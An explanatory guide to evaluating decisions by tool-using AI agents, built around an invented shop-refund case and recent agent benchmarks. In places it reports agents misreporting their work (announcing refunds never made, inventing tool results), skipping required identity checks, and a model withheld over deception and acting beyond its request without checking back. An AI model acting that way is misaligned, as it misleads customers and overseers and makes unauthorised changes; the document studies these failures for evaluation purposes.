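# How to evaluate the correctness of decisions made by tool-using AI agents

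## What counts as a correct decision by a tool-using AI agent?

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling outside software, reading the results and using them to choose its next step. Evaluating one means judging what it did as well as what it wrote. For example, a wrong call to a payment system can move real money even if the agent's message to the customer reads well.

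Tool-using AI agents are now consumer products. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month; individuals had previously needed the $100 plan. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a Wallet feature for US subscribers that completes purchases with the user's approval. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that is now $300 cheaper than when the user bought it a few weeks ago. The agent checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. It can make a mistake in looking up the information, applying the policy or claiming the refund.

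### How an agent works

The model only produces output such as text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Ordinary software around the model runs the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call or a message to the user, and this repeats until the agent stops.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the request until the agent stops. The trajectory is the ordered record of the episode's messages, tool calls and results, and the final state is what the databases and files contain afterwards. These names vary between companies. Engineers at Anthropic, for example, call an episode a trial and a trajectory a transcript.

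Many developers connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that spares them from writing a custom connection for every data source (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to two of its lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *The 2026-07-28 Specification*).

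Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies how a model uses tools held on a server through a client, the program that runs alongside the model. The client requests a list of tools from the server and receives each tool's name, description and argument schema. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and the chosen arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the client passes to the model. If a call fails for a reason the model could fix, such as a departure date in the past, the result includes an error flag and an explanation so that the model can try again. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to deny a call.

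A correctly formed tool call can still be a bad idea. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the standard covers the exchange of context and lets each application decide how to use the model. A refund call with a valid order number and amount is correctly formed even when the customer isn't entitled to the money.

Evaluators care most about the difference between reads, which only retrieve stored data, as when the agent looks up an order, and writes, which change it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive and say whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe, which is important for a tool that pays refunds. Clients should assume that a tool without labels writes data and may destroy it. A March post on the MCP blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) stresses that the labels are hints, since a server can label a tool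 read-only and still delete files. Evaluators therefore have to check the data to know whether an agent changed something.

### An invented refund

In an invented example, a customer places a $120 order on 1 March, and the carrier delivers it on 6 March. On 4 April the customer asks the shop for a refund. The shop's policy, the written rules on what the agent may do and under which conditions, allows refunds to the original card within 30 days of delivery, after an identity check. The request comes 29 days after delivery and 34 days after the order, so the refund is due, but an agent that counts from the order date will refuse it.

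In an error-free episode, the agent checks the customer's identity, reads the order record, finds the delivery date, counts 29 days since then, and calls the refund tool once to return $120 to the original card. It waits for the tool's confirmation, tells the customer what it did, and stops. The agent has to get at least five separate things right.

The most obvious thing to check is the outcome. When the agent finishes, the shop's records should show one refund of $120 to the original card. The agent fails this check if it refuses the refund, refunds $102, or gives store credit.

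An agent can reach the right outcome and still break policy. Suppose a shop's agent pays the correct sum to the correct card without checking who is asking. If the customer is genuine, the payment record looks the same as it would if the agent had checked. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this a corrupt success. The skipped check matters to the shop because the next person who asks may have stolen the customer's order number.

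Then there is the choice to act, refuse or hand the case over to a person. It's tempting to score an agent by how many requests it completes, but some requests ought to fail. Had the carrier delivered on 4 March, the request would have come on day 31 and the right decision would have been to refuse. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, sorts episodes by two facts, whether the task called for a write and whether the agent made one. Applied to the refund, with Im's labels in plain words, that gives four cases:

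| | Agent pays the refund | Agent does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Refund is due (day 29) | Correct action | Missed action |
| Refund is not due (day 31) | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

A premature commitment is a forbidden write, a change to stored data that the policy did not allow in that case. The table is deliberately crude and does not separate handing the case to a colleague from turning the customer away, because both leave the refund unpaid, though they are very different experiences for the customer. Handing over is right when, for example, the identity check gives an unclear result or the order record holds two conflicting delivery dates. In the plain case on day 29, it only makes the customer wait for money that the agent could have paid at once.

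An agent can tell the user something false even when every record is right. Cao and colleagues divide an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating. They check whether the agent's claims about the data match what the tools returned, whether its claims about the rules match the policy, and whether it did what it says it did. For example, an agent might pay the $120 but wrongly tell the customer that the 30 days run from the order date and that the shop has made an exception this once. The customer may then fail to claim a refund they are owed next time. A worse error is a false success, in which the agent announces a refund it never ordered.

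The last thing to check is side effects on other records. While handling the refund, the agent might cancel a second order that is still in transit or overwrite the customer's address. It might also call the refund tool again after a slow reply and pay twice. Someone who checks only the refund record and sees $120 returned to the original card will miss any changes made elsewhere.

Developers already treat some of these aspects as grounds for holding a model back. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model did worse than its predecessor on two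 evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions. OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in computer use and professional work, so its strength at completing tasks evidently did not carry over to staying within scope or reporting its own actions.

How much weight each aspect should get depends on the job. If an agent wrongly refuses a payment, the shop can make it the next day, but money the agent has sent to a stranger is much harder to recover. A single score for "correctness" hides that difference, so Im had human annotators separately label the handling of the task, compliance with policy, and the decision whether to write.

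### Good decisions and good results

Suppose the carrier in the example entered the wrong date and the parcel really arrived on 2 March. The request then comes on day 33 and no refund is due. The agent reads 6 March in the order record, has no other source to check and no reason to doubt the date, and pays the refund. The result is bad for the shop, but it's hard to see what the agent should have done differently. Now suppose the recorded date is correct, but the agent never opens the order record. It guesses that the customer is probably within the refund period and pays. The refund turns out to be due, but the decision was still poor because the agent could have checked the delivery date with one tool call.

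It is fair to judge an agent's decision by what the agent knew, or could have looked up, when it made the decision. Decision analysts have long held this view about human decisions. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) states that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality, and shows that people follow this rule poorly.

In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The physician knew the same things in both versions, and the students had been told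 the odds. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of the pairs, the failure higher in 9.3%, and both equally in the rest.

Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 online participants, also found that outcomes affect how people judge the quality of decisions. Baron and Hershey also report that, across their five studies, the subjects they asked felt they should not take outcomes into account but did so anyway.

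Results are still evidence about decisions, and Baron and Hershey allow two uses for them. When a judge can't tell what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable hint that the decision was bad. We can also learn the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions. The first use matters less for agents than for surgeons, because a trajectory records what every tool returned, and an evaluator can check whether the agent had seen the delivery date before it paid. The second applies fully to agents. One lucky guess is little evidence about an agent, but a hundred refunds decided without opening the order record will include some that were not due.

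"Could have looked up" needs a limit, because an agent can always make one more call. A customer who is owed $120 should not have to wait while the agent reads the carrier's entire history. The evaluator should judge whether another lookup was worth the time and resources given what the agent had seen so far, regardless of how things turned out. Baron and Hershey make the same point about the complaint that a decision-maker should have gathered more information. They note that the complaint is equally true after a good or bad result, but people notice it more after a bad one.

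### Who or what decides that a run was correct?

Software testers faced a version of this problem decades before language models. They call the procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one, since it is often much harder to determine what a program should do with a new input than to run the program on it.

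Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), give the idea a precise form. An oracle D takes a record of what the tester did and how the system responded, and returns true or false. It may have no answer at all for some records. The ground truth G is an imaginary oracle that always has an answer and is always right. For a record *a*, two properties then matter:

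- D is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), so that everything it accepts really is acceptable.
- D is complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), so that it accepts everything that is acceptable.

An evaluator of agents, whether a program, a person or another AI model, is an oracle in this sense. An unsound evaluator produces false passes. For example, a program that checks only for a $120 refund on the original card will pass the agent that skipped the identity check. An incomplete evaluator produces false fails, as when a program that requires an exact list of tool calls fails an agent that harmlessly reads the order twice. Barr and colleagues note that an oracle cannot in general be both sound and complete, and that the ground truth is unavailable in all but the most trivial cases.

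Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks on which researchers compare agents, check each episode against an answer key of outcomes, actions or labels fixed in advance. This guarantees a verdict, but the verdict can be wrong. Anthropic describes a run that failed an evaluation as written even though the agent had found a better solution for the user.

A business that uses an agent usually has no answer key, because nobody has worked out the right response to each new request in advance. Many businesses have another AI model read the conversation and judge whether the agent acted correctly. One of Im's test episodes shows that this judgment can contradict a check against an answer key. A customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so even though the policy did not allow it. The check against the key failed the episode because the database had changed when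 it should not have. The AI model passed the episode, in which the conversation had ended politely and smoothly.

Barr and colleagues write that when no automatic oracle is good enough, the last source of judgement is a human, who may know about informal expectations and norms that nobody wrote down. But people are slow and expensive. Somebody has to open the order, find 6 March and count to 29, then repeat the check for the next customer.

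## Why can an agent have the right information and still decide wrongly?

An agent can open the order, find the right date, 6 March, and still decide wrongly by counting from another date or entering the wrong amount. The shop needs to know which mistake the agent made, because improving the database won't fix a counting error.

### From the record to the decision

Eight things have to go right between the shop's data and a properly handled refund.

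| What has to happen | How it can go wrong in the refund case |
|---|---|
| The record exists | The carrier never sent the shop a delivery date. |
| The agent may see it | The agent's account can open orders but not delivery records. |
| The agent retrieves it | The agent opens the customer's previous order instead. |
| The agent reads it correctly | The agent mistakes the dispatch date for the delivery date. |
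| The agent picks the right source when two conflict | The carrier's log gives 6 March, an old email predicted 4 March, and the agent goes by the email. |
| The agent applies the rule | The agent has both the order date and the delivery date, and counts from the order date. |
| The agent acts | The agent decides to refund $120 but enters $102. |
| The agent reports | The agent pays the card but tells the customer to expect store credit. |

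The agent that counted from the wrong date had all the information it needed. It opened the right order, read both dates correctly, and had the policy in its instructions. But it counted 34 days from 1 March instead of counting from the delivery date, 6 March, and refused the request. Someone who checked only whether the agent had found the delivery date would mark this decision as correct.

Real agents fail at several of these points. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes five failed searches, traced by hand. In three of them, no page with the answer appeared in the results. In another, the results included three of the four right pages, but the agent opened a list of the largest mosques instead and named the wrong mosque. In the fifth, the agent opened the right page but answered "white" when the answer was "red". *EpiBench* (2026), a test of agents that research scientific papers,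 also counts cases where the agent misread figures or tables, or failed to reuse evidence it had collected earlier. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes conflicts between sources among the difficulties built into its tasks.

An early failure hides the later ones. If the agent never opens the order, nobody learns whether it would have counted correctly.

### Access, grounding and correctness

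Access, grounding and correctness are different properties, though people often conflate them. Access means the agent could reach the data. Grounding means its statements match what a tool returned. Correctness means its decision was right under the policy, given what it knew or could have looked up.

Suppose the agent writes: "You ordered on 1 March, which is 34 days ago, so I can't refund you." This decision is wrong even though the agent had access to the order and its statement about the date is grounded, since 1 March is in the record and the subtraction is right. An agent can also make the right decision without grounds for it, like the agent that pays on a guess and turns out to be right.

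The result of an evaluation also depends on what the evaluator compares the answer with. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran agents on simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools and compared the values in each answer with what the correct call would have returned. An agent that looks up Manchester instead of London and accurately reports Manchester's temperature fails this check, but it would pass a looser one that accepts any value returned by any tool. Even the strict check can't show whether the refund decision is right, because the correct record contains both 1 March and 6 March. The evaluator also has to check which date the rule calls for.

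### Handing the agent the records

An evaluator can separate retrieval failures from later failures by running the tasks normally, then running them again with the necessary records given directly to the agent.

In a hypothetical set of 100 refund requests, an agent that searches for the records itself finds the right one in 80 cases and decides 60 of those correctly. It never sees the right record in the other 20 cases but decides 2 of them correctly by luck, so it scores 62%. When the evaluator supplies the right record for all 100 requests, the agent's score rises to 75%.

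- Better retrieval can add at most 75 − 62 = 13 points.
- The other 100 − 75 = 25 points are errors of decision, which remain even with the records in hand.

Perfect retrieval would gain 13 points, although 18 of the agent's 38 failures in the first run happened without the record. Suppose the agent does as well as before on the 80 requests where it had already found the record. To reach 75%, it must then get 15 of the other 20 right, and it had already got two of those right by luck. It would still fail the remaining five because it decides them wrongly even with the record.

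"Errors of decision" here include misreading, trusting the wrong source, misapplying the rule and making a bad tool call, as well as any mistakes in the answer key. The 75% is also an upper limit on what better search could achieve, because the evaluator has already sorted the useful records from the useless ones for the agent. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) measures the effect of that sorting separately. It tests models with four levels of help: the question alone, the concepts needed to solve it, the relevant documents, and those documents mixed with distracting ones. The drop in performance between the last two levels shows how much the distracting documents hurt.

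### What happened when researchers supplied the information

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated bank, in a setting close to the invented example. The agents had 97 customer-service tasks, such as replacing a lost card or disputing a transaction. The bank's rules and the names of many tools were scattered over 698 documents. A task needed 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average, and an agent succeeded only if the bank's database ended in the right state.

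In one version, the agents searched the documents with ordinary computer commands. In another, the researchers put every document the task required into the text the model reads. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks had checked that these documents were enough.

| Model tested | Success when searching (%) | Success with documents supplied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7 | 39.7 |
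| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6 | 36.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 11.6 | 15.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 15 points higher when given the documents but still failed 60% of the tasks. For every model in the table, the remaining error rate was far larger than the gain from perfect retrieval. These models date from late 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores are weak evidence of how today's best agents perform, but the same method can be used to test newer agents.

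The models needed the documents, since they averaged about 2% without any. But giving an agent every document can evidently be much worse than giving it only the ones it needs. When Shi and colleagues put the entire collection into the models' context, the best score was about 12%, compared with roughly 33% for the same models with just the necessary documents.

Shi and colleagues also used language models to sort the failures across all the set-ups. About 14.5% involved products that affect one another. For example, agents recommended a savings account with a bonus for also holding a certain credit card, when another account paid more without the bonus. Another 5% came from doing things in the wrong order. One customer wanted to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is open, but many agents handled the requests in the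 order the customer made them. In about 4%, agents believed the customer over the system. One customer claimed that the bank had approved all his disputes, and many agents paid the credits without checking, although the system had shown them that a dispute was still under review.

*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the right tools for 1,150 office tasks in areas such as customer service, human resources and IT support. The agents' instructions included the relevant policies, but the agents still had to look up the records. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 37.4% of the tasks. Adding up to 15 plausible but unnecessary tools barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, so choosing among tools was not the main obstacle.

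One of their examples closely resembles the refund with two dates. The policy gave three labels for a help article attached to a customer's case: "suggested" if an automated search had found it, "resolution" if it had proved useful after the case was solved, and "applied" otherwise. The agent had this rule and had found the article by automated search, but it chose "resolution" instead of "suggested".

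The researchers then gave agents step-by-step plans written by human experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 16.7% to 55.7% in customer service, from 17.6% to 33.3% in IT support and from 21.6% to 56.5% in human resources. Three weaker models gained 14 to 35 points. This test differs from those that only supply information, because a plan also settles much of the decision by setting out which policy applies and what has to come first. The result suggests that these agents were better at carrying out a plan than at working one out.

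Newer models have done better on these tasks but still fail many of them. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) reran 1,117 of the tasks in July 2026, using its own software to run the models and again supplying the right tools. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, completed 51%. It passed 79% of the individual checks, but a task counts as completed only if every check passes. Human resources (26%) and IT support (28%) remained the hardest areas.

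Supplying the information an agent needs at different stages of a task shows where the agent fails to use it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested two open models on difficult research questions, 25 for one model and 26 for the other. They first put a page containing the answer at the top of the search results, but the agents opened a source with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of episodes. When the researchers put the decisive passage itself into the agent's instructions, accuracy rose by 57.1 points over unaided search for Qwen3.5 and by 26.0 for Nemotron. Even then, in 19 of 51 episodes, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of turns and returned no answer.

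An agent's earlier statements can also lead it to decide wrongly. In a larger experiment without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages containing the answer, with or without the model's own earlier wrong answer in the conversation. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points when the wrong answer appeared as its own confident statement, and by 32.9 points when a user insisted on it. The other three models lost at most 2 points in the first case. When the user insisted, gpt-oss lost 12.6 points, more often because it declined to answer than because it accepted the wrong answer. A shop's agent that has told a customer "30 days from the order" may therefore repeat the mistake after it opens the policy, and a customer who insists on a wrong date may persuade it to abandon the right one.

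### Where better data does help

For some work, retrieval is still the main problem. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on 830 questions whose answers lay in a collection of about 100,000 documents. For five of the six, 52% to 64% of errors came in episodes where the agent never found a document sufficient to answer the question. On the open web, where an AI judge decided whether the agents had gathered enough information, the figure was 68% to 88%.

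Liu and Zhu's sharpest comparison uses the 366 questions on which some agents found such a document and others didn't. Agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. When Liu and Zhu gave the evidence to GPT-4o without search tools, it scored 87.5%, while the agents averaged 59.5% in their real runs. GPT-4o was not one of the six agents, so part of the 28-point difference may come from using a different model.

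The bank tasks and the research questions probably give such different results because they require different work once the information has been found. When a researcher finds the right page, the answer is often written on it. A bank clerk with the right 18 documents still has to combine them and then take several actions in the right order. A refund agent's task is somewhere in between, since the agent has to find one date and apply one rule.

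Sometimes an agent doesn't know what its own actions will trigger. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built an office system full of automatic rules that the agent can't see. In one example, an agent that gives an employee more than three pieces of equipment sees only that its tool call succeeded. The system also lowers the employee's security clearance, and the lower clearance then removes equipment they already had.

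Gupta and colleagues ran 50 tasks with the normal tool responses, then again with a log of every database change. With the log, the share of tasks completed without breaking a constraint rose from 4% to 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 2% to 14% for GPT-5.1. Lacking that information had greatly limited both models, but even with it, Claude still failed 70% of the tasks.

An agent can also decide wrongly because the business hasn't defined its terms. The refund policy counts from "delivery", but a carrier might leave the parcel with a neighbour on 4 March and the customer might collect it on the 6th. If the shop never wrote down which date counts, the agent has to guess. Stale records also lead to wrong decisions. If a carrier corrects a delivery date but the shop's copy isn't updated, an agent that applies the policy perfectly to the old date can refuse a customer who is entitled to a refund.

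The supplied-information test tends to understate these problems because researchers choose documents that are sufficient and consistent. Shi and colleagues generated theirs from a single structured database to ensure this. A company with undefined terms and outdated copies can expect its data to cause more of its errors than the bank results suggest. A vendor's claim that its data connection raised accuracy is worth following up, but without a run in which someone supplied the right records, the claim doesn't show how many errors would remain.

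### Invented results and errors that spread

An agent can also report a result without using the tools. Gurram measured how often 13 agents did this, counting an episode if the agent obtained no tool output but stated a result that only a tool could have supplied. The share of such episodes ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These estimates are low because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge flagged.

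The software around the model causes many of these errors. In 462 of the 469 episodes where a commercial model ran no tool call, the model had written one in the same output as its final answer. The software accepted the answer and ended the episode before running the call. In the shop example, the agent would write the refund order together with the message "I've refunded your $120", and the order would never run.

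The interface can greatly affect this behaviour. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of episodes in Gurram's set-up, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. The percentages therefore describe specific models and software, and all of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Simulated tools were probably not the cause, because in a separate trial with four OpenAI models, the rate of invented results was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

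Gurram also tested the effect of a single early mistake. Gurram intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong value in the correct format, such as another city, another patient's number or a date 180 days off. The agent received the altered call's result and carried on. Gurram then compared each episode with the same model's normal attempt at the same task.

Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the share of wrong episodes rose from 52.4% in the unaltered runs to 74.5% in the altered runs, an increase of 22.0 points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and every call had a valid format, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In 157 of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value.

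Two models seemed almost immune because they rarely ran tools. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran none in 165 of its 175 altered episodes, so there was hardly ever a call to corrupt. A robustness test that ignored how often models ran tools would give high scores to models that didn't do the work.

A panel of three AI judges almost missed the effect, estimating it at 2.5 points. The judges had little information because their reference texts described the tasks without giving the answers, whereas Gurram's program had the result that each correct call would return. For the shop, the danger is that the agent opens the wrong customer's order at the start. It can then read that order correctly, count the days correctly and write a clear reply, and every later step will look fine to someone who doesn't compare the order number with the request.

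### What the agent could have known

An answer can be right and still rest on information that the agent had no business using. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, calls such an answer "state-invalid correct". Flynt's program compares the log of an agent's searches and reads with a written contract, which states what the agent must check and which evidence it may use. It tests for several things:

- **Time limits.** A question about what an employee could have known on 5 March rules out a document from 12 March.
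- **Access rights.** The agent may use only what the person in question could open. A shop assistant's answer should not rest on notes reserved for the fraud team.
- **Verified absence.** An agent that claims something doesn't exist must have looked where it ought to be. "We have no delivery record" is not justified if the agent checked the order and never opened the carrier's log.
- **Causes.** If the agent claims that one event led to another, shared identifiers such as a ticket number must connect the two. It isn't enough that one happened shortly after the other.

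The program gives one score for the answer and one for the path to it, and reduces the total if the agent broke the limits on time or access:

S = (w_a × answer score + w_t × path score) × (1 − v)²

Here v is the rate of violations across the agent's tool calls, and the weights depend on the question. For claims of absence, the answer has a weight of 0.3 and the path 0.7, because saying "no" is easier than justifying it. An agent with a violation rate of 50% keeps a quarter of its score.

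In one of Flynt's cases, the agent had to say whether anyone had created a certain page on 2 March. It said no and gave a fluent explanation, but the page existed, and the log shows that the agent never opened it. The answer scored 0 and the path 0.273, for a total of 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. Two AI judges, given only the question and the agent's prose, scored the same response 0.90 and 0.85. The case shows that a reader can't tell from the prose alone whether the agent checked the page, but not how the judges would have scored the response if they had seen the log.

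In another case, the agent had to decide whether an HR employee could have known about a design discussion. It said yes because she had attended a meeting with the same people. It also opened meeting transcripts that her role did not allow her to read, and the program recorded seven access violations. The formula requires a further deduction for these violations, but the published total of 0.230 is just 0.6 times the path score of 0.384, so none was applied. In this check, "could have known" means "had permission to open the file", although someone can learn things in a meeting without opening any file.

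Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about an invented company. Giving the model tools lowered its answer score from 0.220 to 0.063 on questions about causes and from 0.487 to 0.359 on questions about absence, and raised it only from 0.200 to 0.214 on questions about what a person could have known. In all three cases that Flynt describes in detail, the final answer was also wrong, so an ordinary answer key would have caught the failure. Checks on how the agent reached its answer are most useful when the answer is right but the route to it was not allowed.

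They also depend on a complete log and a good contract. Information that a developer pasted into the agent's instructions never appears in the log as a search. The program drafts the contract from an observed run, so if the agent skipped a necessary check in that run, a human reviewer has to notice the omission and add the check.

### Finding the first wrong step

When an episode goes wrong, the most useful thing to know is where the error began. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can find that point from the trajectory. It defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the wrong result into a right one. If the agent opens the order, counts from the wrong date and then refuses the refund, correcting either the count or the refusal would have led to the right result. The count is the responsible step because it came first.

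The researchers collected 693 trajectories from seven agent systems. The trajectories averaged 7.6 steps, and 443 of them contained an error of this kind. Ten graduate-level annotators labelled the trajectories with help from AI-drafted solutions. They initially agreed on which step was responsible for the error 77.9% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

Thirteen models then tried to find the step. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 41.1% of cases, against 8.7% for random guessing. Errors in using tools, such as a missing call or a wrong argument, were the hardest to find, and the five commercial models found only 11.6% of them on average. Longer trajectories were also harder. GPT-5's success rate fell from 40.3% on trajectories of up to five steps to 23.9% on those with eleven or more.

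These models are no longer current, and the test is harder than everyday work because Liu and colleagues removed the trajectories on which four AI models had all agreed. The low score on tool errors is still plausible, because a wrong order number looks like a right one in the log and a call the agent never made doesn't appear there at all.

The labels are also less certain than the definition suggests. The definition is based on what would happen if a step were corrected and the episode continued from there, but the annotators judged from the written trajectory which step had caused the error. Gurram's altered calls don't have this problem, because the experimenter chose which step to corrupt and could compare the result with an unaltered run.

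## How is the right answer established before the agent is tested?

Testers should write the answer key before they run the agent. If they wait until afterwards, a fluent explanation from the agent may persuade them that whatever it did was reasonable.

If the answer key is wrong, a program that relies on it can grade agents incorrectly. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a study of how to build agent benchmarks, therefore calls a task valid only if a program can check success and the expected final state is correct, meaning that it fits the user's instructions and an agent can reach it from the starting data. Researchers found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, a published customer-service benchmark, and a later version corrects them.

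### Forms of answer key

| Form | In the refund case | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Reference final state | A copy of the shop's database with one $120 refund added | Tasks with a single right result |
| Required and forbidden writes | Refund $120 to the original card; change no other order | Tasks where the agent could do damage elsewhere |
| Assertions | A programmed check that refunds on this order total $120 | Tasks with several acceptable results |
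| Expert labels | A returns specialist marks the request "pay", "refuse" or "hand over" | Judgement calls that no program can compute |
| Rubric (a list of graded criteria) | Two points for giving the customer the right reason, one for the right amount | Explanations, reports and advice |
| Confirmed finding from a past case | The carrier's later investigation showed when the parcel arrived | Investigations |

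A reference final state is easy to produce. Someone does the task correctly once and saves a copy of the database. A program then compares the agent's database with the copy. This catches every stray change, but it also fails an agent for harmless differences, such as a differently worded note on the order. Assertions check only what their author thought of, so they can miss stray changes. A sensible compromise is to write assertions for the changes the agent should make and require everything else to match the starting records.

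*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of check to test agents on 24 kinds of request, from processing returns to fixing software. In one task, the agent has to book a train and a hotel for a conference and repair a return journey disrupted by a timetable change. One check covers the final bookings. Another covers whether the agent followed the rules throughout, so an agent that books a first-class ticket fails even if it cancels the ticket later. A third compares the itinerary the agent sent to the traveller with the actual bookings and their cost.

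The scoring programs compute the right answer from the original data and the rules, without calling the code behind the agent's tools. If they used that code, a tool that miscounted days would cause the same error in the answer key.

Experts can label either the case or the finished episode. A label on the case, such as "this customer is due a refund," applies to every agent that faces it. If experts instead label the episode, for example as "this agent handled the request well," someone has to judge each new run.

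### A full key for the refund

A key for the refund on day 29 needs seven parts, including some details that the example has not needed so far.

1. **Starting records.** The date is 4 April. The customer placed the $120 order on 1 March, paid with a card ending in 4417 and has had no refund. The carrier delivered the parcel on 6 March, and its log agrees with the order record. The same customer has a second order in transit.
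2. **Facts only the user holds.** The customer knows the order number and the postcode that the identity check asks for, but gives the postcode only when the agent asks. They don't want store credit. They wrongly believe that the 30 days run from the order date.
3. **Policy.** The agent gets the same text that the author of the key used: refunds go to the original card within 30 days of delivery, after an identity check. The text also has to state that the day after delivery is day 1 and that a request on day 30 is still in time.
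4. **Required changes.** The records gain one refund of $120 on this order, to the card ending in 4417.
5. **Forbidden changes.** The agent may not pay before the identity check, pay twice, issue store credit, or alter the second order, the customer's address or anyone else's records.
6. **What the user must be told.** The agent tells the customer that the shop has refunded $120 to the original card. It may not call this an exception or confirm the customer's mistake about the 30 days.
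7. **Permitted variation.** The agent may read the records in any order and as often as it likes, choose its own words, and leave an internal note on the order.

Testers can easily forget the date in the first part. If the agent sees the real date instead, the right decision changes on 6 April, when the request falls on day 31, and agents that count correctly start to fail against the answer key.

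The right answer depends on the facts the user has as much as on the records. Suppose another language model plays the customer, and the tester forgets to give it the postcode needed for the identity check. No agent can then complete the check, so the right decision is to hand the case to a colleague. An agent that does so will be marked wrong if the answer key lists a refund.

A single rule also needs more than one answer key. For the same request with delivery on 4 March, the key should list no changes and require the agent to tell the customer the real reason for the refusal. For a version with two conflicting delivery dates, the correct answer is to hand over the case. Zhu and colleagues put several decisions into a single task in which a customer wants to return or exchange five items from one order, and the agent passes only if it treats every item correctly.

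### Testing the key

The first test is to have a second person solve the task with the policy, the request and the agent's tools, but without the answer key. If this person refuses the refund, or asks whether day 30 counts, the tester should look for a gap in the policy before faulting any agent's answer. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of planning problems such as scheduling and routing, uses a similar test, in which an AI agent tries to solve each new task from the public information alone. When its solution fails, the developers work out whether the fault lies in the solution, the instructions, the data, the checking program or the task itself, and people then review the complete task.

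Next, a reference solution that is known to be correct has to pass the task's checks. *SkillsBench* (2026) rejects any task whose reference solution fails a check. The reference solution should work under the same limits as the agent. Zhu and colleagues' solutions use only the tools that an agent can call, and need 10 to 18 calls. A developer who instead edits the database directly confirms that the checks accept the right final state, but may miss that the agent doesn't have permission to create it.

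An agent that does nothing must fail the test. This is easy to ensure when a refund is due. But if refunds are allowed for 30 days and the customer asks on day 31, an agent that crashes at the start leaves the payment records exactly as they should be. If the answer key covers only those records, the crash counts as a correct refusal. The tester can require a truthful reply to the customer, or count the refusal only if the same agent also pays a refund requested on day 29.

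An evaluation should also measure how often an agent could pass by guessing. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run experiments to measure hidden quantities, calculates that the best fixed answer, given without running any experiments, would pass in 4% of cases on average. By contrast, an agent that always pays refunds would score 80% on a set of refund tasks in which 80% of customers are owed one.

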